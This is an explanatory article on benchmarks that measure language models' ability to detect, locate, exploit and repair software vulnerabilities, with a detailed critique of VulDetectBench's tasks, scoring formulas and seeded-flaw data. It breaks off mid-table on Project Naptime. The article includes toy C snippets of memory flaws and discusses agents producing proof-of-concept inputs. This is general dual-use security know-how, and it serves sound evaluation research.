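# Benchmarks for code security in language models: graded tasks, synthetic and real code, and choice of programming language

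## What a code-security test consists of

A code-security benchmark is a fixed set of programs and questions that researchers use to measure how well a language model handles security flaws in software. In the simplest kind, the model reads one function and says only whether it is flawed. In the most demanding kind, it works in a whole software project with a compiler and a command line, and must find a flaw, prove that it is real and fix it. Government evaluators use suites of such tests to follow the progress of leading models, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research. The same model can score very differently depending on the test's design.

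### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A weakness is a kind of programming mistake that can harm security, such as writing past the end of a buffer (a block of memory reserved for some data). A vulnerability is a specific weakness in a specific program that an attacker could use. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of each. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives every type of weakness a number, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives every reported vulnerability an identifier. NIST, the US standards institute, dates CVE to 1999. One type of weakness can cause many vulnerabilities in many products, as MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains, so many CVE records often share a single CWE number.

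CWE-787, the out-of-bounds write, is a good example because it fits in three lines of C. This is a shortened version of an illustration in MITRE's *CWE-787* entry:

```c
int id[3];     /* room for three numbers: id[0], id[1], id[2] */
id[2] = 345;   /* the last valid place */
id[3] = 456;   /* out of bounds */
```

C counts from zero, so the last line writes to a fourth place that the array does not have. C does not require a check of the index at run time, so the number goes into whatever memory follows the array, where it may do nothing visible, crash the program or overwrite another value. C++ allows the same error, since both languages leave bounds checking and much of memory management to the programmer. Java and Perl manage memory themselves, and MITRE counts them as safe from buffer overflows except where they call code in another language. In June 2025, the US National Security Agency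 and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly urged developers to adopt such "memory-safe" languages (NSA, 2025). Memory errors are common in C and C++, which is one reason many benchmarks contain only code in those languages.

Whether a weakness is a vulnerability often depends on code elsewhere in the program. Black (2025) points out in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)* that a few lines may look like a buffer overflow when the rest of the program has already filtered the input or takes it only from a reliable source. A test item that consists of one function can therefore leave out the information needed to tell whether the function is vulnerable.

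### Six abilities

Researchers test at least six abilities under the heading of code security.

| Ability | What the model returns | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether code is flawed | Yes or no | Comparison with a label |
| Naming the type of flaw | A CWE number or name | Comparison with a label |
| Locating the cause | A function or some lines | Comparison with marked lines |
| Producing a proof of concept (PoC) | An input that triggers the flaw | Running the program on that input |
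| Repairing the flaw | A changed program, or patch | Running the PoC and the project's own tests |
| Writing secure code | New code | Tests, an analysis tool or a judging model |

A model that does well on one of these tasks may do poorly on another. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) on discovery, PoC and repair in sequence. The agents wrote patches at a high rate but struggled to find flaws and produce PoCs, which lowered their results for the whole sequence. On EVMBench, a benchmark on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on repair once testers told it which mechanism was broken, as *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports. EVMBench's designers concluded that most of the difficulty of repair lay in finding the flaw. A high repair score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing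 what the model was told.

Writing secure code is a different task, because a program can work correctly and still be open to attack. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cites two benchmarks, BaxBench and CWEval, that run generated programs, which often turn out to be correct but insecure.

Answers that name the vulnerability type are hard to score because the CWE list is a hierarchy. CWE-787 sits under the broader CWE-119 (any improper operation on a memory buffer) and above the narrower CWE-121 (an overflow in the part of memory called the stack). If the label is CWE-121 and the model answers CWE-787, its answer is mostly right but scores zero under exact matching. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026) lists this among the limits of its results.

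### The parts of a benchmark

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. For code security, it helps to divide a benchmark further into the code, the question, the ground truth, the oracle, the metric, and the scaffold and budget. CyberGym-E2E has all of these in fairly clear form.

The benchmark's code comes from 139 open-source projects with 920 past vulnerabilities. The median item has 1,811 files and 613,227 lines, too much for any model to read carefully in full. The task has two versions. In the end-to-end version, the agent must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. In the patch-only version, it receives a working proof of concept and the crash log, and only has to repair the flaw.

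The ground truth is what the benchmark treats as the correct answer, here a proof-of-concept input (PoC) that triggers the flaw and the developers' fix. Both derive from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on random inputs and records the failures. Shi and colleagues searched each project's history for the change after which the recorded input no longer triggered the flaw, and took that change as the fix. They discarded cases where the description of the change was uninformative or included unrelated work. This first step removed about half of the candidates.

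An oracle is the procedure that decides whether an answer is right. In CyberGym-E2E, the oracle runs the program with sanitizers (checkers compiled into it that report memory errors and similar faults while it runs), and the PoC counts if it triggers a vulnerability. A patch has to remove the fault and pass tests written by the project's developers, which a human expert reviewed for coverage. Other benchmarks compare the answer with a stored label, use a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it), or have a second language model judge the answer. *TOSSS* (2026), which compares 15 benchmarks for secure coding, objects to the last method because these benchmarks are meant to test whether language models are reliable on security.

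The metric combines many verdicts into one number. For agents it is commonly pass@1, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. Pass@1 can hide large differences between agents. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of repository auditing and repair, ran eleven agents and found that some with similar pass@1 differed widely in how much they gained from further attempts and in how much each attempt cost.

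The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and the budget is the time or money the model may use. Both can affect the score, though neither is part of the model. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 earned 35.8% of the available points for detection under one scaffold and 30.8% under another. The gap is six vulnerabilities out of 120, and some of it may be chance, because the two set-ups finished different numbers of tasks (35 and 38 of 40). It is still large enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

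### Counting right and wrong answers

Detection tests need a metric that accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms. Suppose a benchmark has 100 flawed functions and 100 safe ones, and a model answers as follows.

| | Model answers "flawed" | Model answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Function is flawed | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Function is safe | 30 false positives | 70 true negatives |

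Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are right: 80 / (80 + 30), or 73%. Recall is the share of the flawed functions that it catches: 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that it wrongly flags: 30 / (30 + 70), or 30%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.76

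F1 can make a model look better than it is. A model that answers "flawed" every time, without reading the code, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% on this balanced set, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Precision also depends on the mix of items. If a model with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 30% checked 10,000 functions, of which 100 were flawed, it would raise 2,970 false alarms alongside 80 correct ones, and its precision would fall to under 3%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a developer would face.

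Some datasets do not support all of these measures. A set without safe examples cannot yield a false-positive rate, a limitation that *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) acknowledges in its own design. Recall is hard to measure in real software because nobody knows how many flaws remain unfound, so Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision. Precision can also be underestimated, because a warning about a genuine flaw outside the known set may count as a false positive. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) notes this problem in its test of tools on 265 known vulnerabilities.

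### Three questions about validity

Bean and colleagues borrow the term construct validity from psychological testing for the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks they reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict condition for agent benchmarks, that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability in question. Its example of failure is τ-bench, a customer-service test that includes some deliberately impossible requests. An agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks. In code security, the more common worry is that a model has memorized the answers. *PatchBench* (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol and at most $5 per task,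 on SEC-bench, a set of C and C++ repair tasks, and Codex passed 97.3% of them. All of those vulnerabilities were already public, so the agent may have reproduced fixes from its training data, and the score alone doesn't show whether it recalled the fixes or reasoned them out.

A benchmark's ground truth and its oracle can both be wrong. When researchers infer labels from security fixes, a wrong inference puts a wrong label in the ground truth. An oracle can accept a bad patch. *PatchBench* warns that a patch may stop the one crash that the test checks for while leaving the flaw in place, or may break something else in the program. Zhu and colleagues found errors of this general kind large enough to change conclusions. Applying their checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

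Benchmark results may not carry over to other code. The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set, often chosen because they were easy to obtain; 12.3% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review drew only on readily accessible datasets. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a survey of vulnerability detection with few labelled examples, found that many studies use only a handful of projects or a single language, and that performance tends to drop when the coding style or the type of flaw changes. Rankings can also change, and in *CWE-bench* no agent was best in every language or in every class of weakness. Lbath and colleagues go further, arguing that benchmark scores do not establish what a system has achieved on real software, because benchmark targets are specially prepared.

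### Where the test programs come from

How well a benchmark does on these questions depends heavily on where its code comes from. NIST provides the standard division in its *Software Assurance Reference Dataset*, which holds more than 450,000 test programs in C, C++, Java, PHP and C#. Black sorts them into production programs, which people actually use; production programs with bugs injected by testers; and synthetic programs, which people or other programs wrote specifically for testing. Most of the collection is synthetic code of a page or two. The rest includes a little over 170 full-sized production programs and 7,770 variants made by injecting bugs into about a dozen applications.

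Black gives three properties that an ideal test set would combine: realistic code, complete knowledge of the bugs, and a large and varied supply of them. Each of the usual sources has two. Ordinary production software is realistic and plentiful, but nobody knows all of its bugs. Synthetic programs come in huge numbers with every bug marked, but they don't look like the code people write. Production code with CVE reports is realistic and has known bugs, but such cases are few and lack variety. Bug injection is meant to provide all three properties, but it has only partly succeeded because the quality of the bugs tends to fall as the process becomes more automatic. Many of the flawed programs in the collection also have a repaired version, so testers can measure false alarms as well as correct detections.

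NIST's software-assurance group began the collection in 2005 to test static analysers. The US National Security Agency added Juliet, a very large synthetic suite, in 2011, and the NIST group later traced 228 CVE reports to the source code responsible. Early tests for language models also used short pieces of code. PrimeVul (2024) consists of single functions, each judged separately, of which about 7,000 are vulnerable and far more are not. Later tests used whole projects. BountyBench took 40 paid bug reports from 25 systems and set separate tasks to detect, exploit and patch. CyberGym set 1,507 tasks, each giving the agent a description of a vulnerability and the surrounding codebase and requiring a PoC. *ExploitBench* (2026) cites a best result of 20% on CyberGym. By November 2026 Lbath and colleagues had documented agents that found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software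 without human intervention, and the newest tests are designed for agents that can work this independently. In *CWE-bench*, which appeared in October 2026, the agent receives a real repository with no diagnosis and must find the flaw before repairing it.

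## VulDetectBench: five graded tasks on C and C++ programs

VulDetectBench, a June 2024 benchmark by Liu, Gao and colleagues, tests language models with five questions about short C and C++ programs. The first is whether the code has a vulnerability, and the last is which line triggers it. The researchers tested 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0. They reported accuracy above 80% on detecting flaws and naming their type, but below 30% on the more detailed questions. They concluded that the models judged code by its general appearance and did not understand how the flaws worked.

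Far stronger models have since replaced all 17, so the scores are out of date. The benchmark is still worth examining because it combines a series of tasks ordered by difficulty, a mixture of constructed and supposedly real code, and a restriction to two related languages, all of which affect what its scores mean.

### The five tasks

| Task | What the model must give | Items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
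| 1. Existence | Yes or no | 1,000 | Accuracy, F1 |
| 2. CWE type | One of five options | 500 | Strict, moderate |
| 3. Key objects and functions | The data objects and function calls that may lead to the flaw | 100 | Macro recall, micro recall |
| 4. Root cause | The line or lines where the flaw originates | 100 | Two line-overlap scores |
| 5. Trigger point | The line or lines where the flaw takes effect | 100 | Two line-overlap scores |

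Tasks 3 to 5 use the same 100 programs, which also appear in Tasks 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues say in one passage that Task 2 uses the same 1,000 items as Task 1, but their table lists only 500 for Task 2. They kept every item under 4,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), which is at most a few hundred lines of code.

The Task 1 instructions cast the model as an experienced analyst and warn that the code may have vulnerabilities, which could encourage it to answer "yes". Task 2 is multiple choice, with five options: the exact CWE type, a broader type up to four levels above it in the CWE hierarchy, two unrelated types, and "No Vulnerability", which is always wrong. Strict scoring gives one point for the exact type and half a point for the broader type, while moderate scoring gives a full point for either, so a model can earn credit without identifying the exact type.

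Tasks 4 and 5 distinguish a flaw's root cause from its trigger point, which a yes-or-no question does not. In their overview, Liu and colleagues use the example of a null-pointer dereference (CWE-476), in which a program uses an address that points to nothing. The root cause may be a line that fails to reserve memory, and the trigger point a later line, possibly in another function, that tries to use that memory. Liu and colleagues criticized earlier benchmarks for using single functions as items, because this often separates the cause from the effect. They also expected the later tasks to be harder, and more useful because an analyst has to locate a flaw to fix it.

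### Scores of the 2024 models

These are the first of the two scores on each task, in percent, for nine of the 17 models. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.43 | 92.96 | 20.21 | 24.26 | 13.00 |
| ERNIE 4.0 | 85.01 | 72.50 | 27.87 | 11.77 | 22.43 |
| Gemini Pro | 73.10 | 70.10 | 13.03 | 14.64 | 7.56 |
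| Mixtral 8×22B | 81.82 | 77.80 | 30.26 | 17.49 | 6.17 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.10 | 77.90 | 16.49 | 6.40 | 3.14 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 71.30 | 37.60 | 17.81 | 5.36 | 4.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.40 | 62.30 | 22.83 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.45 | 26.00 | 9.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 48.60 | 31.30 | 7.79 | 0 | 0 |

Scores drop sharply after Task 2 for almost every model. No single model scored over 80% on both of the first two tasks, which weakens the claim of over 80% on them. ERNIE 4.0 and Mixtral 8×22B passed 80% on Task 1, and only GPT-4 did so on Task 2 under strict scoring.

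Liu and colleagues found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, with gains of up to 46.9% on Task 1 and 115% on Task 2. The 115% gain comes from Vicuna, which scored 31.30% in its 7B version and 67.30% in its 13B version. But random guessing would earn about 31%, so the gain is measured from a baseline that shows almost no skill. In the Llama 3 family, the 70B model did worse than the 8B model on all five tasks. It also scored below chance on multiple choice, which is unexpected for a model that size. A likely explanation is that it often failed to answer in the required form. If so, its scores measure how well it followed the format more than what it knew about security.

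Liu and colleagues also tested Flawfinder, a conventional static analyser. They chose it because it accepts code fragments, while many analysers need a program that compiles. Flawfinder gave no correct results on any of the five tasks and raised many false alarms. The researchers concluded that language models were not yet good enough at the detailed tasks to replace traditional tools, but a comparison with one tool that failed cannot support that conclusion.

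### Whether the ladder runs from easy to hard

GPT-4's score rose by more than 21 points from Task 1 to Task 2, and the scores of Qwen 14B and Vicuna 13B also rose. Scores should fall from each task to the next if the tasks are ordered by difficulty, so these two tasks differ in more than difficulty.

One difference is the score a model would get by guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no test, guessing scores 50%. On Task 2, a random choice among five options scores 30% under strict scoring, because one option is worth a full point and another half a point, and (1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.30. Under moderate scoring, it gets 40%. Vicuna 7B's strict and moderate scores, 31.30% and 42.00%, are barely above these levels. If we assume Task 1 is balanced and rescale each score so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1, GPT-4 gets 0.43 on Task 1 and 0.90 on Task 2, so allowing for chance makes the reversal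 larger. Gemini Pro's raw score falls slightly between the two tasks, but its rescaled score rises from 0.46 to 0.57.

Task 2 also has no safe programs, so a tendency to call safe programs vulnerable lowers a model's score on Task 1 but not on Task 2. GPT-4's accuracy and F1 on Task 1 together show that its correct "yes" answers outnumbered its correct "no" answers by more than three to one, which suggests that it called many safe programs vulnerable.

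The two Vicuna models show how much a tendency to give one answer can affect the scores. The 7B model's accuracy of 48.6% and F1 of 65.27% correspond to 483 correct "yes" answers and only 3 correct "no" answers out of 1,000 items, so it said "yes" to nearly everything. The 13B model's accuracy of 57.6% and F1 of 31.17% correspond to 96 correct "yes" answers and 480 correct "no" answers, so it mostly said "no". The larger model has higher accuracy but a much lower F1, and neither was good at telling flawed code from safe code.

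The answer options in Task 2 may make the correct one too easy to guess. The exact type and its broader parent are related, while the other two types are unrelated to the answer. A model that knew the CWE hierarchy could find the related pair, pick the narrower type and usually be right without reading the program. The results don't show that GPT-4 did this, but its 92.96% score is not reliable evidence that it understood the code.

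From Task 3 onwards, the model has to produce its own answer instead of choosing one, so guessing adds almost nothing to its score. Part of the drop in scores after Task 2 therefore comes from the change of format. A test that offered five candidate lines for the root cause would be a fairer comparison with Task 2.

Tasks 4 and 5 can be compared most directly because they use the same programs and scoring. Of the 13 models that scored above zero, nine did worse on the trigger point (Task 5) than on the root cause (Task 4) by the first score. This gives some support to ranking Task 5 as the harder of the two. But with only 100 programs, a score near 24% has a margin of error of up to about eight points either way, so small gaps between models mean little.

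### The 100 shared programs

The first two tasks include many programs that the others lack, so Liu and colleagues separately analyzed the 100 programs common to all five. They compared GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Qwen 14B, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B in two ways. The first comparison scores each model on every task across all 100 programs. The second scores a model only on programs where it succeeded at the previous task, so its score for naming the type of flaw, for example, covers only flaws it had already detected.

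This sensible design removes the difference in samples. On the shared programs, GPT-4 did worse on Task 2 than on Task 1, the reverse of its overall result. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that some of its success on Task 1 came from biased judgement. They also noted that models that detected a flaw, and even named its type, often could not identify the objects, functions or lines involved. This is the main evidence for their view that the models lacked a deeper understanding.

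However, all 100 programs are flawed. A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% on Task 1 on this subset, so a lower score on Task 2 should be expected from any model that leans towards "yes". The analysis can't distinguish a model that detected that something was wrong from one that would also have answered "yes" for safe code. A repaired version of each program would have helped, since a model that detects the flaw should change its answer when the flaw is removed.

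The failure on the later tasks is more informative because a habit of saying "yes" cannot explain it, but it may have more than one cause. Tasks 3 to 5 require the model to output only code, and the scoring compares that code with the marked answer, so a model that correctly described the root cause in a sentence could score zero. Four of the 17 models scored zero on both Tasks 4 and 5, which looks more like a failure to follow the format than an inability to find any relevant line.

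### What the formulas measure

Task 3 has two scores, which Liu and colleagues call macro recall and micro recall. The macro version works out recall for each program and averages the results, and the micro version pools the answers from all the programs first. With TP for correct items that the model listed, FN for correct items it missed and FP for wrong items it listed, the printed formulas are:

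```text
macro recall = average over programs of  TP / (TP + FN)
micro recall = total TP / total (TP + FP)
```

The second formula is precision, not recall, in both the first version of the paper and the revision of 14 June 2024.

The micro-recall scores are almost certainly recall, which would make the printed formula a misprint. The formula divides by TP + FP, the number of items that a model listed, so each model would have its own denominator. Yet all 17 scores are whole multiples of 1/834, to the two decimal places given. GPT-4's 16.07% is 134/834, Mixtral 8×22B's 24.10% is 201/834, and the lowest score, ChatGLM3's 0.12%, is 1/834. A denominator common to all the models has to be the number of correct items in the answer key. Because recall carries no penalty for wrong answers, a model could raise its score on Task 3 by listing every object in the program.

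The line-overlap scores for Tasks 4 and 5 have a similar problem. If the answer key marks lines 40 and 41 as the root cause and the model returns lines 41 to 44, the two sets share one line and together cover five.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of the marked lines that the model returned | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| Precision: share of the returned lines that are marked | 1 / 4 | 25% |
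| Intersection over union: shared lines divided by all lines in either set | 1 / 5 | 20% |

If the model instead returned an entire 100-line function containing both marked lines, its recall would be 100%, but its precision and intersection over union would each be 2%.

Liu and colleagues call the first of their two line scores the Union Recall Score (URS). Their formula divides the shared lines by the "Result Output Lines", which would make the score a measure of precision, equal to 25% in the example. The second score, ORS, divides the shared lines by the union and would be 20%. They say they added ORS to stop models from scoring well by returning large amounts of code.

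These definitions can't be right for the published numbers. ORS is defined as dividing by the union, which contains every line of both sets, while URS divides by one set alone. ORS should therefore never be higher than URS, but it is higher in 22 of the 26 pairs of non-zero scores. GPT-4, for instance, has a URS of 24.26% and an ORS of 27.07% on Task 4, and 13.00% and 17.85% on Task 5. The simplest explanation is that the two definitions are swapped and URS is the score that divides by the union. It is unclear whether ORS would then be precision or recall.

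The four exceptions belong to ERNIE 4.0 and the two Mixtral models. On Task 2, these three models and Llama 3 70B have moderate scores below their strict ones, although moderate scoring is always at least as generous as strict scoring if each reply names one option. The table may list some of these models' pairs of scores in reverse order. If so, ERNIE 4.0's 22.43% on Task 5, apparently the best result of all, is its more lenient score, and 10.38% is the score to compare with GPT-4's 13.00%. That would fit the comment by Liu and colleagues that ERNIE's answers contained a lot of irrelevant material.

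The main pattern still holds, since the scores on Tasks 4 and 5 are low on either measure. But these scores are averages of partial credit, so GPT-4, which scored 24.26% on Task 4, may have located more than 24 of every 100 root causes and lost credit for returning neighbouring lines.

### "Real" programs with seeded flaws

Liu and colleagues list eleven sources of code. Eight are well-known open-source programs marked "Real": Subversion, Wireshark, Tree, PostgreSQL, OpenSSL, grep, FFmpeg and Gimp. The others are Juliet, the large synthetic suite in NIST's collection, and Devign and Big-Vul, two datasets of functions from real projects. Because many of the vulnerability labels in Devign and Big-Vul are wrong, they used only functions labelled as safe from these two. All the flawed code in the benchmark therefore comes from Juliet or the eight open-source programs, and the 100 programs in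 Tasks 3 to 5 come only from those eight.

The eight programs are real, but their flaws were inserted deliberately. Liu and colleagues cite test suites in NIST's Software Assurance Reference Dataset for seven of them, and NIST's pages for all eight carry a notice that the suite uses data from STONESOUP, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. STONESOUP aimed to develop tools that automatically make software vulnerabilities harmless, and testing these tools required large programs with flaws in known places. According to IARPA's *STONESOUP Phase 3 Test and Evaluation Report* (2014), the test team selected suitable applications and injected a target weakness into them. The resulting collection has 7,770 C and Java cases based on 16 open-source programs in which vulnerabilities "have been seeded", according to NIST's *IARPA STONESOUP Phase 3*.

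The case counts confirm the connection. NIST's *Apache Subversion 1.8.3 Test suite #7* has 638 cases, the same number Liu and colleagues give for Subversion. The counts also match for NIST's *Wireshark 1.10.2 Test suite #8* and *Gimp 2.8.8 Test suite #18*, with 637 cases each, and *GNU Grep 2.14 Test suite #3*, with 380. The eight entries in the paper add up to 4,582, the number of C cases Black reports for the third phase of STONESOUP.

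The descriptions of the flaws also suggest that they were inserted deliberately. In the Wireshark suite, one recurring case reads input and, if it finds a character that is neither a letter nor a digit, sets a pointer to null and then tries to copy from it. NIST describes the same flaw in the same words in its *Tree 1.7.0 Test suite #6* and *FFmpeg 1.2.2 Test suite #17*. A network analyser, a directory lister and a video converter are unlikely to have acquired the identical mistake by accident. NIST's *PostgreSQL 9.2.4 Test suite #5* and *OpenSSL 1.0.1e* share a different set of flaws, which concern the timing of threads and signals. NIST also logs a "completed injection" in its records of one PostgreSQL case and one case based on Gimp.

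The example in Liu and colleagues' overview seems to be one of these templates. It is labeled as an OpenSSL test case, and the model's answer places the root cause in `my_malloc`, a function that allocates memory according to the size of the input. NIST describes a similar flaw among the Wireshark cases, where a wrapper around C's memory-allocation function `malloc` returns nothing when the requested size is above 512, and the program then tries to use the missing buffer. If so, the flaw in the OpenSSL example was inserted by a test team rather than made by OpenSSL's developers.

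The "Real" label would be fair if it referred only to the code surrounding the flaws. But Liu and colleagues describe the 100 programs as a vulnerability dataset from "real engineering", which a reader would naturally take to mean flaws that programmers had made. The label probably came about because the host programs are widely used and NIST describes the Wireshark suite as a "Network traffic analyzer containing CVEs", which sounds like a set of reported vulnerabilities.

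The inserted flaws are unlike ordinary ones. Delaitre, Black and colleagues found in *SATE VI Report* that the inserted snippets had no connection with the flow of control or data in the host programs, and that the weaknesses were "not representative of bugs made by real programmers". An ordinary vulnerability often depends on assumptions made elsewhere in the program. If an inserted snippet is largely self-contained, a model can analyse it with little knowledge of the surrounding code, which may make the task easier. But the test team also deliberately varied the complexity of the data and control flow, which might make the task harder in some ways. We therefore can't infer from the low scores on Tasks 3 to 5 how the same models would have done on naturally occurring flaws.

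One clear benefit of seeding was that the test team knew what it had inserted, so the cases came with detailed notes on how each flaw arises and takes effect. Ordinary vulnerability reports rarely mark the root cause and the trigger point so precisely. Liu and colleagues give a label accuracy of 1.000 for all eight programs, and they used these notes to design the detailed tasks.

In Task 1, a model could also gain points by recognizing the style of test code and answering "yes", because the flawed programs come from Juliet and STONESOUP, while at least some of the safe ones come from ordinary projects through Devign and Big-Vul. Some STONESOUP cases are very easy to recognize because they contain a variable called `stonesoup_second_buff`. Liu and colleagues deleted obvious hints before testing, so the models may never have seen that name, but removing names does not make a test program look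 like ordinary software.

The length limit makes the items even less realistic. IARPA's test team chose host programs of up to 2.2 million lines and aimed for an average of 500,000. VulDetectBench uses extracts of under 4,000 tokens, so the model doesn't have to search a whole program for the relevant part.

### Why only C and C++

Liu and colleagues restricted the benchmark to C and C++ because many open-source libraries and operating-system kernels use these languages, and because manual memory management in them often leads to serious vulnerabilities. They considered the ability to find flaws in large C and C++ programs "highly representative". In a brief statement of limitations, they say that future versions could cover more programming languages and types of vulnerability.

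The mix of flaws does not fit the second reason very well. The five most common types in Tasks 1 and 2 are injection into operating-system commands (CWE-78), injection into directory queries (CWE-90), two forms of access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-23 and CWE-36), and running code or commands from an untrusted source (CWE-114). None is a memory error, and most can occur just as well in Java or Python. In Tasks 3 to 5 the most common type is the null-pointer dereference, followed by integer underflow and three kinds of injection. Memory errors may still be numerous in total, because CWE splits them into many types. IARPA's C cases, for example, covered 17 types of memory corruption but only one type of null-pointer error.

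## Programs written or altered to contain a known flaw

All the flawed code in VulDetectBench comes from collections whose makers put the flaws in deliberately. This method gives testers exact labels, matching safe versions, and as many items as they need, including new ones that no model has seen in training. But the programs, or at least the flaws, may be unlike anything a developer would write, and a model may score well by learning the test-maker's habits.

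### Juliet

The National Security Agency used a program to generate Juliet, its 2011 test suite. The 2012 version has 61,387 C and C++ programs and 25,477 Java programs, according to Black, and the agency later added 28,881 in C#. The suite is this large because each base program appears in up to 30 variants, which make the same mistake in more roundabout ways. These simplified lines illustrate the idea:

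```c
/* base program: the buffer has ten places, numbered 0 to 9 */
data = 10;
buffer[data] = 1;

/* control-flow variant: the condition is always true */
if (five == 5) { data = 10; }
buffer[data] = 1;

/* data-flow variant: the write happens inside another function */
data = 10;
write_to_buffer(data);
```

A tool has to work out that the condition always holds to catch the second version, and follow the value into another function to catch the third. If it finds the flaw in the base program but misses it in the data-flow variant, the tester learns that it probably failed to follow the value between functions. Juliet also includes safe functions to match the flawed ones, so testers can measure false alarms.

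Juliet is much less suitable for language models than for the static analysers it was built to test. The flawed functions have "bad" in their names, the safe ones have "good", comments point out the flaw, and the file names begin with its CWE number. Black repeats Nascimento's warning, from a 2023 master's thesis, that a model may classify the functions by their names and learn nothing about the vulnerabilities.

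Testers can remove names and comments, but the thesis also found Juliet's cases so alike that their variations may give only "the illusion of diversity". At 30 variants each, the 61,387 programs derive from about 2,000 base programs. A model trained on some variants of a base program has in effect seen the answers to the rest, and the suite has been public for 15 years. A high score on Juliet is therefore weak evidence of ability, even though the labels are precise.

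### CASTLE

*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller set of 250 C programs that security experts wrote by hand. The set covers 25 types of weakness, with six flawed and four safe programs for each. The programs average 42 lines, the longest has 164, and none contains more than one intended flaw. The researchers stopped at 250 so that people could check every item.

Their scoring rule penalises false alarms. A tool earns five points for finding the flaw in a program, plus up to five more if the type ranks high in MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, and loses a point for each extra warning. On a safe program it earns two points for reporting nothing and loses a point for each warning. A perfect score is 1,250, and a tool that never reports anything gets 200. These are some of the results from early 2025:

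| Tool or model | Flaws found | Safe programs with no warning (of 100) | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 126 | 60 | 73 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 148 | 41 | 166 | 956 |
| ESBMC (formal verification) | 53 | 91 | 32 | 661 |
| CodeQL (static analyser) | 45 | 79 | 49 | 634 |
| CBMC (formal verification) | 18 | 100 | 0 | 536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 22 | 337 | 417 |
| Splint (static analyser) | 23 | 36 | 1,027 | −598 |

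DeepSeek R1 found 22 more flaws than o3-mini but scored lower because it raised more than twice as many false alarms. CBMC, which tries to prove mathematically that a program is free of certain errors, found 18 flaws but scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which found 83. These rankings depend on the scoring weights, and a team able to check many warnings might reasonably prefer DeepSeek R1.

The instructions given to the models may also have encouraged false alarms. They listed five points for a correct finding and a one-point penalty for a false one, but omitted the two points for not flagging a safe program. Under the stated rule, a warning raises the expected score whenever it has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Even o3-mini, the top scorer, flagged 40 of the 100 safe programs.

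Dubniczky and colleagues also report inconsistent counts. They say that o3-mini found 126 of 150 flaws (84%), but their table gives it 36 misses and a recall of 78%. The evidence on false alarms is still good, because experts wrote the safe programs specifically to measure them.

CASTLE can't show how a model would do on a large program. In a preliminary test, Dubniczky and colleagues merged several safe programs into one file of more than 400 lines, and the models tended to report flaws that weren't there. With one real flaw hidden in the file, most models failed to detect it reliably. Current models are much stronger, so this test is weak evidence of their limits, but it is a reason not to assume that scores on 42-line programs apply to longer code. The test set is also fixed and public, and the researchers acknowledge that vendors could tune their tools to it.

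### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

A benchmark can avoid memorized answers by generating new programs at random. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a test suite from Meta, does this for several kinds of flaw, including memory errors in C and C++. Each program is about 100 lines long, and the model has to supply an input that triggers the flaw. The generator creates a working input along with each program, so every test has a solution. Answers are checked by running the program on the model's input, which leaves much less room for dispute than judging a written explanation.

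The models did badly, and most scored zero on the buffer-overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt "cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, showed that much of this failure came from the set-up. The original test showed the model the source code and required an immediate answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Their system, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. It also checked each proposed solution automatically, so the model could make several independent attempts and succeed if any of them worked. These are its results for two models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

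| Tests | Model | No tools, 1 attempt | No tools, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
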